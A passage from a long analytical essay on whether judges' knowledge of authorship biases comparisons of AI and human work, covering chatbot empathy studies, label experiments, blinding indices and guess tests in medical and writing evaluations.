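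Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the AI replies followed a formula. About 90% of them opened by restating the problem and reassuring the person that the feelings were normal, then moved on to advice or information. So did 61% of the human replies. None of the AI replies mentioned the writer having had a similar experience, whereas 68% of a separate sample of popular Reddit replies did. A judge may find one formulaic reply thoughtful but, after reading hundreds, find them tiresome or recognise where they came from. Few of the clinicians are likely to have read that many by 2023.

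### Fifteen studies of empathy

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) covers 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared the empathy of chatbots and healthcare workers. AI scored higher in 13 of them, and the two exceptions were both in dermatology. Pooling the 13 studies with usable data gave a standardised difference of 0.87 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). This means that a randomly chosen chatbot reply would seem more empathic than a randomly chosen human reply about 73% of the time.

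Fourteen of the 15 studies blinded their judges. The remaining one didn't mention blinding, was one of the two that favoured the dermatologists, and reported too little data to be pooled. The figure of 0.87 therefore comes entirely from judges who didn't know the source, and doesn't directly measure how patients would respond if they knew they were using a chatbot. Howcroft and colleagues make this point, and note that real services have to disclose the use of AI.

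Individual results also varied widely around the average, from −0.99 in the dermatology study that could be pooled to 2.08 for replies to patients' complaints. The study by Ayers and colleagues was near the top, at 1.91. Only one study used a validated empathy questionnaire instead of a home-made scale, and its chatbot led neurologists by just 0.15. One study isn't enough to establish that better questionnaires shrink the lead, but it is a reason not to treat the average of 0.87 as the size of a single, general effect.

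None of the judges had asked the questions themselves, and many were clinicians. Some studies used patients as stand-ins for the people who had asked. In one, 64 patients rated ChatGPT's answers 4.18 out of 5 for empathy and physicians' answers 2.70. Patients and clinicians sometimes disagreed, but neither group consistently favored the chatbot more than the other did. In a study of lupus, rheumatologists rated the chatbot clearly higher in Chinese but not in English, while patients rated it clearly higher only in English.

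### The same advice under different names

To predict how disclosure would change these leads, we need to know the effect of the label alone. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) measured this effect with 1,050 people in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*. Everyone read the same four exchanges, about giving up smoking, colonoscopy, agoraphobia and acid reflux. One group believed a physician had written the advice, another believed an AI chatbot had, and a third believed a physician and AI had produced it together.

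The AI label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28, but had no detectable effect on how easy the advice was to understand. People didn't simply mark everything down, in contrast to the experiment where pictures seemed less bright under an AI label.

Advice credited to a physician and AI together scored no better than advice credited to AI alone, although the joint label was accurate because a physician had edited text from ChatGPT. In the first experiment, Reis and colleagues excluded only people who didn't finish, which avoided the problem that weakens the estimate from Ruben and colleagues. The second experiment, with 1,230 people in the UK, did exclude those who misreported the label (about one in ten of those who finished), and the results followed much the same pattern.

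In the second experiment, the AI labels also reduced people's willingness to follow the advice by at least 0.31 standard deviations. But about as many people saved a link to the supposed chatbot (18.5%) as to the supposed physician service (19.3%). These results don't necessarily conflict, because people may be curious about a chatbot without being willing to follow its medical advice.

Subtracting the typical label effect of 0.27 from the pooled lead of 0.87 leaves 0.60, which would lower the chatbot's chance of seeming more empathic from 73% to about 66%. This is only a rough guide, because the two numbers come from different judges and scales, and a label may have a larger effect when judges see both replies together. The typical label effect would have to be about three times as large to cancel the average lead, but it would be enough to cancel the leads over the neurologists (0.15) and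 the rheumatologists (0.23).

Studies disagree about whether AI keeps its advantage once its role is disclosed. Howcroft and colleagues cite one in which AI-assisted replies in emotional-support chats lost their advantage once people learned about the AI. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared AI with trained crisis responders, among others. Judges in that study still found the AI replies more compassionate when they knew who had written them. The bias against AI could be equally strong in both cases and erase the AI's lead only where that lead was smaller.

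The content of health advice can affect its credibility about as much as the label does. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) showed 1,502 Americans advice attributed to a nurse, a specialised "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. On a five-point scale, credibility averaged 3.53 for the nurse, 3.13 for the AI nurse and 3.21 for ChatGPT. Advice that fit common sense averaged 3.46, while equally accurate advice that would surprise people averaged 3.12. In the chest pain scenario, surprising advice scored 0.48 points lower.

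Calling the AI a nurse and saying it was trained on medical data made no significant difference. However, people who were more sceptical of doctors tended to see the AI nurse as more competent, though the correlation was weak (0.18). So a sample with many such people could show a smaller bias, and one recruited through a hospital might show a larger one.

(Landrum and colleagues deleted the data of anyone who couldn't identify the source. The remaining groups were similar in size, with 487 to 527 people each, which is mildly reassuring, but nobody can now check who dropped out.)

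### Relationship advice and emotional support

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) studied advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. It used a crossed design like the one in the study of patients' questions, and added a group that saw no label. The table gives GPT-4's lead in points on a five-point scale, calculated from the published averages.

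| Rating | No labels | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Detects the person's feelings | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Seems to share those feelings | −0.17 | −0.23 | 0.03 |
| Seems motivated to help | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

The simple model fits these results well. Averaging the true-label and reversed-label leads on each measure gives 0.44, 0.52, −0.10 and 0.32, all close to the leads without labels. True labels cut GPT-4's lead on quality and motivation by almost half, but GPT-4 stayed ahead on both.

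Festor and colleagues describe the evidence for a bias against AI as limited because none of the label effects in this experiment, with 641 people, met their threshold for significance. In their second experiment, with 500 people, the effect on quality was about 0.26 standard deviations. Reis and colleagues found an effect of almost exactly the same size for empathy and called it an anti-AI bias, so the two teams' results are more alike than their descriptions suggest.

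The first experiment has two weaknesses. It excluded 288 people who couldn't recall their instructions, which left 268 under the AI label, 218 under the human label and 155 with no label. These uneven groups suggest that the label affected who stayed in. The experiment also used only the 50 texts from each source that earlier readers had found most human. This made it harder for readers who saw no label to guess the source, but it also made the texts a poor sample of what GPT-4 usually writes.

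Most of these judges were reading replies meant for someone else. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025), participants instead described their own emotional situations and then received a reply. AI wrote the replies, but each was labelled as coming from either a person or AI. Across nine studies with 6,282 participants, people found replies labelled as human more empathic and supportive, and reported more positive emotions and fewer negative ones after receiving them.

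The effect held across short and long replies, different delays and different language models. Since AI wrote all the replies, the studies estimate only *b*. Yin and colleagues compared human and AI replies in an earlier study, which Festor's team reviews. An AI reply made people who had described a painful situation feel more heard than a human reply did, provided they believed a person had written it.

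Rubin and colleagues also found lower ratings among people who suspected, without any prompting, that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply. As with the poems, people may have suspected AI because they already had a low opinion of the reply.

### A newspaper ethicist and GPT-4

Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, answers readers' moral dilemmas in a *New York Times* column called The Ethicist. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) had GPT-4 answer twenty of these dilemmas after giving it one sample of Appiah's writing to imitate. They chose columns published after the model's release, so it couldn't have learned his answers in training.

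Members of the public then saw both answers to each dilemma, either with the true sources or with none. With the sources shown, Appiah's advice scored 0.28 points higher for usefulness than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale. With the sources hidden, GPT-4's scored 0.11 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance (interval −0.01 to 0.24). People picked GPT-4's answer as more useful in 46.8% of cases with the sources shown and 53.7% with them hidden.

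The ratings changed by 0.39 points, or 0.25 standard deviations. The change in choices also converts to about 0.25 standard deviations, using the method from the writing experiments and assuming that people without labels suspected both answers equally. This agreement is useful because the analysis of ratings was exploratory, while the analysis of choices was planned. The estimate for readers of Queneau is the same, and the effects that Reis and colleagues found are similar.

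Before seeing any advice, another group said they would rather hear from an AI in only 27.4% of cases. Reading the answers seems to have persuaded some people, but part of the rise could be due to a change in the question, from which source they would prefer to which answer was more useful.

In a pilot study, Meincke and colleagues asked experts in ethics, including four pastors and a rabbi, to judge only unlabelled answers. The experts chose GPT-4's answers 55.5% of the time, which was not significantly different from half in so small a group. Nobody tested whether experts would react to the label as the public did.

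### Five physicians, blinded and unblinded

Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, had the same five physicians at an Israeli hospital judge AI answers unblinded and then blinded. In the first stage, each physician put five difficult cases to three AI systems and rated the answers, knowing which system had produced them. In the second, researchers prepared four answers to each case, three with the AI systems and one by hand, and the physicians rated them without knowing the source of each.

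The median rating of the AI answers was 4 out of 5 in both stages (*p* = 0.90). For several reasons, the study can't support the conclusion that blinding makes no difference to experts.

The study was too small to reliably detect a bias of 0.25 standard deviations, like the one in the ethics study. The team calculated that it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.52 points if ratings had a standard deviation of 1, which is more than twice as large. The 75 ratings in each stage also came from only five physicians, so one lenient physician would contribute fifteen of them.

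The physicians' beliefs also changed little between the stages. In the blinded stage, they knew that a human had written one of the four answers, so a physician with no other clue would have put the chance that any given answer was by AI at 75%, compared with 100% in the unblinded stage. Under the simple model, the average score should then move by only a quarter of *b*. If *b* were −0.3 points, the expected difference would be 0.075 points, about a seventh of what the study could detect.

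The answers also differed between the stages. In the unblinded stage, the physicians ran the chats and could ask up to ten questions about each case, so they could steer the system towards what they needed. In those answers, 99% of the references were relevant, compared with 86% in the answers the researchers prepared. If the physicians gave lower ratings because they knew the answers came from AI, the better answers could have hidden that effect, and so could the physicians' satisfaction with searches they had conducted themselves.

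It is unclear whether the physicians saw the same cases in both stages. Ben Shitrit and colleagues say in the text that the cases differed, and list this as a limitation, but their figure captions say the cases were the same. They also describe a statistical test for matched pairs in the methods but name one for independent groups in the results. If the cases did differ, easier questions in one stage could also have raised or lowered the ratings.

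No one who rated a human answer knew that a human had written it. Even a much larger version of this study could therefore have shown only how blinding affects the scores of AI answers, not how it affects the gap between AI and human scores.

The blinded stage is more informative as an ordinary comparison. The physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability, new information and clarity, though not significantly higher overall. Researchers trained to review the medical literature wrote the human answers, and they may have been better at this task than the AI systems of the time. The physicians were not thorough even when blinded. About 65% of the references from one system, GPT-o1, did not exist, and this had no apparent effect on their satisfaction.

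### Does empathy need a human author?

People may give lower empathy scores to a reply they know a chatbot wrote out of prejudice, or because the recipient really is getting less empathy. Dutton's argument about paintings is stronger here. On many accounts, empathy is something the person offering it feels, and a kind sentence is only a sign of it. If a chatbot feels nothing, a patient who learns that it wrote the sentence also learns that the sign was misleading.

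Psychologists don't agree on what "empathy" covers. "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees," Mark Davis says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*. The questions that Festor and colleagues asked helpfully separate detecting someone's distress from sharing it. A reader can mostly tell from the text whether a reply detects distress, but not whether its author shares it, so she has good reason to change her answer to the second question when she learns that the author is a chatbot.

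If people are reporting accurately, an AI label should lower ratings of shared feeling and care more than ratings of understanding. The evidence is mixed. Rubin and colleagues found that the label effect came mainly from replies that emphasised sharing and caring. In the break-up experiment, the label lowered both kinds of rating by nearly the same small amount, 0.12 points for detecting feelings and 0.13 for sharing them. In Guo and Chen's *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians* (2025), 249 people trusted a human physician's diagnosis more than an AI's but didn't rate the two differently on relationship or emotion, which is almost the reverse of the expected pattern.

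In *Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), the psychologist Anat Perry, who co-wrote the nine-study paper, argues that real empathy is a sign of how close someone is to us and whether they will stand by us later, because it takes time and effort. A friend who sits up with you at 2 a.m. gives you reason to expect their help in the next crisis, but a chatbot would do the same for anybody. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI* (Perry, 2026), she reports experiments in which replies that seemed to take a person more effort also earned more trust, which a dislike of machines alone wouldn't explain.

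But the human in these experiments is usually a stranger too. A physician answering a forum post, or an anonymous participant in an online study, won't be there for the next crisis either. People may be applying a rule that works well among friends to a situation where it isn't very informative. It's also hard to see the low score for advice by a physician and AI together as accurate, because readers who knew that a physician had taken part rated it no higher for empathy than advice with no physician.

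Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, focus on how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and argue that they could do good whether or not there is real feeling behind them. But the label changed how people felt in Rubin's studies, so even someone who cares only about recipients' feelings needs to know what happens after disclosure, which blinded scores can't show. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) describes a stronger view, held by some writers, that patients must sense real feeling in a carer to get the medical benefits of empathy. Testing that view would require patients who know the source and a measure of how well they recover, rather than blinded strangers rating a transcript.

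Blinded judges are appropriate for testing whether chatbots write kinder-sounding replies. Testing whether patients will feel better cared for by a chatbot requires patients who know who wrote each reply and are judging answers to their own questions. Even good ratings from these patients might not predict whom they would turn to. In one set of experiments, reported in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, participants rated the AI's empathy higher but kept choosing the human.

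## Whether blinded judges can tell anyway

Most researchers who found chatbots more empathic than doctors hid the source from their judges. But some of those judges may have recognised the chatbot's style. In the simple model, a confident guess about the source changes a score as much as a label does.

Researchers can check for this with a *guess test*, in which blinded judges guess the source of each piece. The researchers can then summarise the answers in a *blinding index*, which measures how far the guesses depart from chance.

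### Three ways to score the guesses

The three indices in use come from medicine, where statisticians wanted to know whether people in a drug trial had worked out who was getting the drug. *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials* (Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang, 2025) compares them. Their definitions apply equally well to comparisons of AI and human work.

The James index dates from 1996:

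James index = ½ × [1 + *d* + (1 − *d*) × *k*]

Here *d* is the share of "can't tell" answers, and *k* compares the number of wrong guesses with the number expected by chance. *k* is −1 if every guess is right, 0 if the guesses are at chance, and +1 if they are all wrong (given equal numbers of AI and human pieces). The index runs from 0, when every judge names the source correctly, to 1. Blinding is usually considered adequate if the index is above 0.5.

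The Bang index, from 2004, is the share of answers that are right minus the share that are wrong, calculated separately for each source. "Can't tell" answers count towards the total but as neither right nor wrong. Zero is ideal, 1 means everyone identified the source, and −1 means everyone named the wrong one.

Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024), in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*, proposed the simplest of the three indexes. In a comparison of AI and human work, it is the share of AI work that judges call AI minus the share of human work that they call AI. This is pA − pH, which multiplies *b* in the model, so it directly shows how much of the provenance bias survived the blinding. Petroff and colleagues prefer not to offer judges a "can't tell" option. If a study offered one, they split the "can't tell" answers evenly between the two sources, whereas Muñoz Laguna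 and colleagues drop them.

The table shows five patterns of guesses. Each row assumes 100 answers about AI work and 100 about human work, with the same pattern for both.

| Right, wrong, can't tell | James | Bang (each source) | Simple, "can't tell" split | Simple, "can't tell" dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 50, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no guesses left |
| 50, 0, 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
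| 15, 0, 85 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 0, 100, 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The James index gives a perfect score of 1 both to judges who have no idea which work is the AI's and to judges who are always wrong. Provenance bias doesn't affect the first group, who report the true lead *D*, but it makes the second group behave as if someone had reversed the labels.

The indices differ most in the case where 15 judges guess right, none guess wrong and 85 say "can't tell". This is good blinding by the James and Bang indices. But if the "can't tell" answers are dropped, the simple index is 1, total failure, because everyone who guessed was right. Which result is fair depends on what the 85 judges meant. Some judges say "can't tell" because they have no idea, and others because they have a hunch they don't care to defend.

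The way researchers ask the question also affects the answers. Petroff and colleagues describe a trial of a heart procedure in which some patients had only a sham operation. The share of patients who said they didn't know which they had received was 29% at one hospital and 72% at another, although both followed the same protocol.

The Bang index has a different weakness. It relies on blinded judges guessing each source equally often. If suspicious judges attribute 90% of the work from each source to AI, the Bang index is 0.8 for the AI work, which looks like a serious failure of blinding, and −0.8 for the human work. The simple index is correctly 0. Something similar happened in an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed. All 42 patients who had real acupuncture thought it was real, but so did 19 of the 21 who had sham acupuncture.

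They also reanalysed a trial in which cardiologists reviewed initial readings of heart scans by either an AI system or human sonographers. In 43% of cases, the cardiologists said they couldn't tell which had made the reading. When they guessed, they were right 57% of the time. This gives a simple index of 0.14 if the "can't tell" answers are dropped, or 0.08 if they are split evenly between right and wrong. At most about a seventh of any label effect would therefore have remained.

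### A guess test in the emergency room

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) compared AI with physicians on the records of 76 real emergency patients in Boston. Two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, and two senior physicians each listed the likely diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other physicians, both co-authors, scored every list from 0 to 5 by how close it came to the patient's final diagnosis. The table shows how often a list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it.

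| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival (triage) | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Seen by emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

An earlier version, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues' *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), explains how the team disguised the lists. Software extracted the diagnoses, a language model spelled out the abbreviations, and the team cut every list to five entries. A colleague compared 100 disguised lists with the originals and found one whose meaning had changed. Cutting the lists could still have lowered the score of a human or AI that put the right diagnosis sixth.

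The graders also tried to guess the source of each list. One was right 15.2% of the time and answered "can't tell" 83.6% of the time. The other was right 3.1% of the time and answered "can't tell" 94.4% of the time. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding was successful.

The 15.2% figure is far below chance because it counts every "can't tell" as a failure to identify the source. The grader gave a definite answer for only 16.4% of the lists, or about 150, and got about 139 of those right, an accuracy of 93%. The other grader made far fewer guesses and got only about 55% right, which is close to chance.

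One grader could evidently recognise some of the lists. That grader's James index is about 0.85, where 1 means perfect blinding. If the guesses were spread evenly between AI and human lists, the simple index without the "can't tell" answers is also about 0.85, but on that scale 1 means blinding failed completely.

The preprint has nearly the same figures for the grader who guessed more often (14.8% right and 83.5% "can't tell"). For the other grader, it gives 2.7% right and 84.6% "can't tell", which would mean more than four in five of that grader's definite guesses were wrong. The 84.6% is probably a misprint for 94.6%, since the *Science* version gives 94.4%.

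Even so, the diagnostic result looks safe at triage. Splitting the "can't tell" answers gives the better guesser a pA − pH of 0.14. At that value, knowing the source would have had to raise the AI's success rate by 84 points to produce o1's lead of 11.8 percentage points over the stronger physician. An effect that large isn't believable when the grader is comparing a list with a known diagnosis. If the guesser had hunches behind the "can't tell" answers and they were right 60% of the time, pA − pH would rise to 0.31, and the bias would still have to be 38 points. The lead at admission is much more fragile, but it was only two patients in 76 and wasn't statistically significant.

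The paper also contains five experiments on written cases, and the preprint's methods don't describe any blinding for these. One compared probability estimates with reference values and needed no judge. In the other four, physicians graded answers from o1-preview, and the team compared the grades mainly with scores that physicians and GPT-4 had received in earlier studies. The graders presumably knew whose answers they were grading, since they saw only one system's.

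Some of the resulting gaps are too big for ordinary provenance bias to explain. On one set of cases, o1-preview got a perfect score for its written reasoning on 78 of 80 responses, compared with 28 of 80 for senior physicians. On another set, its median score was 97%, compared with 74% for physicians using conventional resources, but the estimated difference of 20 points had a confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. A little leniency from an unblinded grader would matter there, and so would a change of graders between the old study and the new one, which blinding the new graders wouldn't have fixed.

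### Judges who guess wrong

The *New England Journal of Medicine* has long published difficult cases in which an expert physician explains the reasoning behind a diagnosis. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) introduces CaBot, an AI system that writes the same kind of discussion. Five hospital physicians read 31 pairs of discussions, each with one by CaBot and one by the journal's expert, and judged which was by CaBot and which by the expert. They identified the source correctly for 16 of the 62 texts, or 26%.

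The 62 guesses aren't independent, because identifying one text in a pair also identifies the other. In effect, the physicians got about eight pairs right and 22 wrong, and were unsure about one. Random guessing would produce a split at least that uneven, in either direction, 1–2% of the time. That probability would be higher if one or two of the five physicians gave most of the wrong answers.

Buckley and colleagues conclude that the physicians couldn't distinguish CaBot's discussions from the experts'. But unless the result is a fluke, the physicians could distinguish them and mislabeled them, since random guessing would have been right more often. The James index for these guesses is about 0.74, comfortably above the usual threshold for successful blinding, so the index is a poor test of whether judges can tell the sources apart.

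The physicians also scored 22 of the pairs from 1 to 5 and rated CaBot higher on all four measures, including the overall quality of the diagnosis and how well it was justified. Their wrong guesses could have helped CaBot, because a prejudice against AI would have lowered the human scores more, as it did with the poems. If the unsure pair is counted as neutral, pA − pH is −0.45. If these physicians took 0.3 points off for work they believed was by AI, as readers did for empathy in the study of patients' questions, the formula gives a distortion of −0.3 × −0.45, or about +0.14 points in CaBot's favour.

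The order of the tasks may have made this worse. The physicians apparently named the source before they scored the text, so they had already committed to a belief about who wrote it.

CaBot's designers had also built it to pass as a human expert. They told it to reproduce the style of two expert discussions supplied with each case, discouraged bullet points, and adjusted the system after physicians commented on early examples. This imitation could reduce the accuracy of judges' guesses to chance, but it doesn't explain why accuracy fell below chance.

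One physician's comments suggest a reason for the wrong guesses. The physician described CaBot's text as having "Human speech patterns, well reasoned, very relevant to history" and the human expert's as having "AI speech patterns". Two of the three reasons for calling CaBot human are compliments. If physicians assume that the better discussion must be the human one, and CaBot's is better, they'll guess wrong even if nothing revealed which text was the AI's. In that case their guesses followed from their scores, and CaBot's lead needs no correction.

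### What a guess can tell us

Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, found the same ambiguity in a larger set of guesses. They took six reader questions from a Swedish newspaper's advice column, each answered by a mental health professional, and had GPT-4 answer them too. After removing obvious signs of AI such as bullet points, they asked 43 licensed clinicians, nearly all psychologists, to rate the answers and guess who wrote them.

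The clinicians guessed right 45% of the time, which was not significantly different from chance. But their ratings closely followed their guesses. The table shows mean ratings out of 5.

| Rating | AI answers | Expert answers | Believed to be AI | Believed to be expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific quality | 3.46 | 3.21 | 2.93 | 3.75 |
| Shares the reader's feelings | 3.45 | 3.05 | 2.42 | 4.12 |
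| Understands the reader's feelings | 3.67 | 3.39 | 2.91 | 4.19 |
| Motivated to help | 3.66 | 3.27 | 2.83 | 4.13 |

In 93.55% of cases, the clinicians also preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias in favour of experts, but the clinicians were guessing who wrote each answer. A psychologist who finds an answer cold may decide that a machine wrote it, which would produce the same result without any bias.

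In the label experiments, where researchers randomly assigned what judges believed about authorship, an AI label lowered empathy ratings by roughly 0.3 points on a similar scale. The gap for shared feelings here is 1.70 points, more than five times as large. It seems more likely that most of this gap comes from clinicians inferring the author from the quality of the text, though clinicians may be more prejudiced against AI than the public.

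The choice of explanation doesn't change the main result much. With an accuracy of 45%, pA − pH is −0.10. If the whole 1.70-point gap were bias, wrong guesses would account for 0.17 of the AI's 0.40-point lead for shared feelings, and the lead without them would be 0.23. If *b* were −0.3, they would account for only 0.03.

Drug trials have a similar problem, because when a drug works, patients can guess correctly which treatment they got even if the blinding was perfect. Sackett, a prominent critic of testing blinding by asking patients to guess, argued in *Measuring the success of blinding in RCTs* (2007) that guesses collected at the end of a trial can't be separated from people's hunches about whether the treatment works.

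The 2001 version of the CONSORT reporting guideline included a request for researchers to report how they had tested the success of blinding, but the 2010 revision dropped it. Webster, Bishop and colleagues, in *Measuring the success of blinding in placebo-controlled trials*, accept that the test can mislead, but question whether researchers should dismiss it so quickly. The current version, set out in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, covers who was blinded and how, but has no item for a guess test.

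The request to test whether blinding worked may never have had much effect. According to *Sham controls in device trials for chronic pain*, a review by Hróbjartsson found that only 31 of 1,599 blinded trials had reported such a test. Researchers in some fields still want such tests, and *Methodological and reporting recommendations for clinical trials in Nutritional Psychiatry* tells researchers to test everyone they describe as blinded.

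Sackett's objection also applies to judges of AI work, where it is harder to avoid. Petroff and colleagues recommend asking trial patients to guess their treatment soon after they receive it, before the drug has had time to work. There is no equivalent time to question a judge, because she notices an essay's quality as she reads it.

Another difference from drug trials makes judges' guesses somewhat more informative. People in a drug trial usually associate a good result with the new drug, so they tend to guess correctly when the drug works. Judges who associate good work with people will tend to guess wrongly when the AI system is good, as the CaBot physicians may have done. If an AI system wins and its judges also identify it correctly, that association can't explain their guesses. They must have either recognised the system's style or expected better work from AI. The emergency-room grader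 who was right 93% of the time must have done one of these, though the published figures don't show which.

### Readers at chance and readers who are almost never wrong

Ordinary readers are bad at recognising AI text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes earlier research in which 4,600 people in six experiments judged self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%. Knowledge of the subject may not help. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study by Hadan and colleagues in which peer reviewers in human-computer interaction were not significantly better than chance at identifying AI-written abstracts in their own field.

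Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, reached the same conclusion about news. They report 2,318 judgements by 1,054 people, who rated each text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average rating for human texts was almost the same as for texts by six AI models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because about 98% of the texts were by AI, which left very few human ones for comparison. They also report that each person judged at least five texts, which would make at least 5,270 judgements, not 2,318. The models were also old, and included GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2.

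Some readers do much better. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, collected 150 articles from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and had AI models write another 150 with the same titles and similar lengths. Five freelancers who often used AI for writing or editing read all 300 without training or feedback. The majority opinion of the five was wrong about one article.

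In the first batch, four people who rarely or never used AI for writing read the same articles. The results give pA and pH directly:

| Readers | AI articles called AI (pA) | Human articles called AI (pH) | pA − pH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four who seldom used AI for writing | 56.7% | 51.7% | 0.05 |
| Five frequent users | 92.7% | 4.0% | 0.89 |

If these people had scored the articles as blinded judges, about a twentieth of the label effect would have remained among the inexperienced readers and about nine tenths among the frequent users, so blinding the frequent users would have achieved almost nothing. The inexperienced readers were also nearly as confident as the frequent users, averaging 4.03 out of 5 compared with 4.39, so an organiser can't identify which judges can tell AI articles from human ones by asking how sure they are.

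The frequent users mostly relied on vocabulary (words such as "vibrant" and "crucial"), formulaic structure and vaguely optimistic endings. They also often pointed out that human authors repeat "says", while AI models use alternatives such as "notes". Having an AI model paraphrase the articles hardly affected the results. Inexperienced readers wrongly took any unusual word as a sign of AI, and expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than AI models, when people make more.

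Five people are a small sample, and Russell and colleagues didn't choose them at random. They found one reader who did extremely well and recruited four more with similar backgrounds. Ability varied even among these five. One identified at least 86% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by o1-pro, a newer model, and none when o1-pro had instructions to sound more human. This reader had taken informality as a sign of a human author. All the AI articles came from 2024 models, so these rates may not hold for current models.

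The difference between the two groups makes it harder to choose judges. Professionals are often the best people to assess professional work, but many of them now use AI every day, so the most qualified judges may also be the hardest to blind. This could affect evaluations such as OpenAI's GDPval, in which professionals grade work by both people and AI and may recognise the AI's work by its style. A finding that the public can't recognise AI text doesn't show that a panel of experienced editors can't.

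### When the AI style disappears

Changing the AI's style can also change whether judges prefer its writing to a human's. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate award-winning authors such as Salman Rushdie and Han Kang in up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions and the same twenty sample passages per author. The writers and 516 college-educated members of the public then judged pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing the sources. No writer judged a pair that included their own work.

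For 30 living authors, the team also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works. The table shows how often readers chose the AI excerpt. They had to choose one.

| Readers | Question | AI with instructions only | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Better written | 27% | 58% |
| Trained writers | Closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Public | Better written | 57% | 70% |
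| Public | Closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

(The percentages for AI with instructions only are calculated from the published odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained writers' original preference for human work as six- to eight-fold, but their ratio divides the AI's odds of winning by the human's, which squares the odds. On quality, the writers chose the human excerpt a little under three times as often.)

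The trained writers' preference therefore reversed, which suggests that they had been recognising the AI text and marking it down. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, flagged 97% of the excerpts written from instructions and only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the more confidently Pangram identified an excerpt as AI, the less the trained writers liked it. After fine-tuning, this penalty largely disappeared. The public never penalised detectable text much, which is consistent with ordinary readers being unable to recognise it.

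But nobody asked the readers to guess, and a program's ability to detect AI text doesn't show that people did. The features that give AI text away can also lower a score for good reasons. The original excerpts were detectable partly because they were dense with clichés, which a writing teacher would mark down in anyone's work. If the readers were responding to such faults, the reversal reflects an improvement in *D*. Clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between detectability and the trained writers' preferences, and all three stylistic features the team measured together accounted for about a quarter. The rest could come from readers recognizing AI text, or from faults of style that nobody measured.

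The label experiments give a rough limit on how much of the improvement recognition could explain. Suppose the trained writers had recognised every excerpt written from instructions and none from the fine-tuned models. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare label effects, a bias of about 1.2 standard deviations would be needed to raise the win rate on quality from 27% to 58%. The largest bias in the writing experiments was 0.70, which would explain about 60% of the rise, and a more typical 0.25 would explain about a fifth. Much of the improvement was therefore probably real, unless the trained writers were more biased than the readers in those experiments. They may have been, since they were in effect judging a competitor for their jobs.

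The two sets of excerpts also differed in other ways. The fine-tuned models covered 30 authors rather than 50, all were versions of GPT-4o, and each contributed a single excerpt, which the readers compared with three human ones. A guess test with the same trained writers would have shown whether they had recognised the original excerpts. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a report in the *New Yorker* that accomplished novelists struggled to tell the work of fine-tuned models from human writing, so the blinding may have held for at least the fine-tuned half of the experiment.

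## What capability evaluations do now

The readers in that experiment at least saw excerpts with no names attached. For many published evaluations of AI, it's hard to find out whether the researchers hid the source at all.

### How often researchers blind their judges

Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated the output of language models. The researchers reported blinding their judges in 41 of the studies (29%) and leaving them unblinded in 20 (14%). In 80 (56%) they didn't mention it either way. (That makes 141, so one study is missing from the count.)

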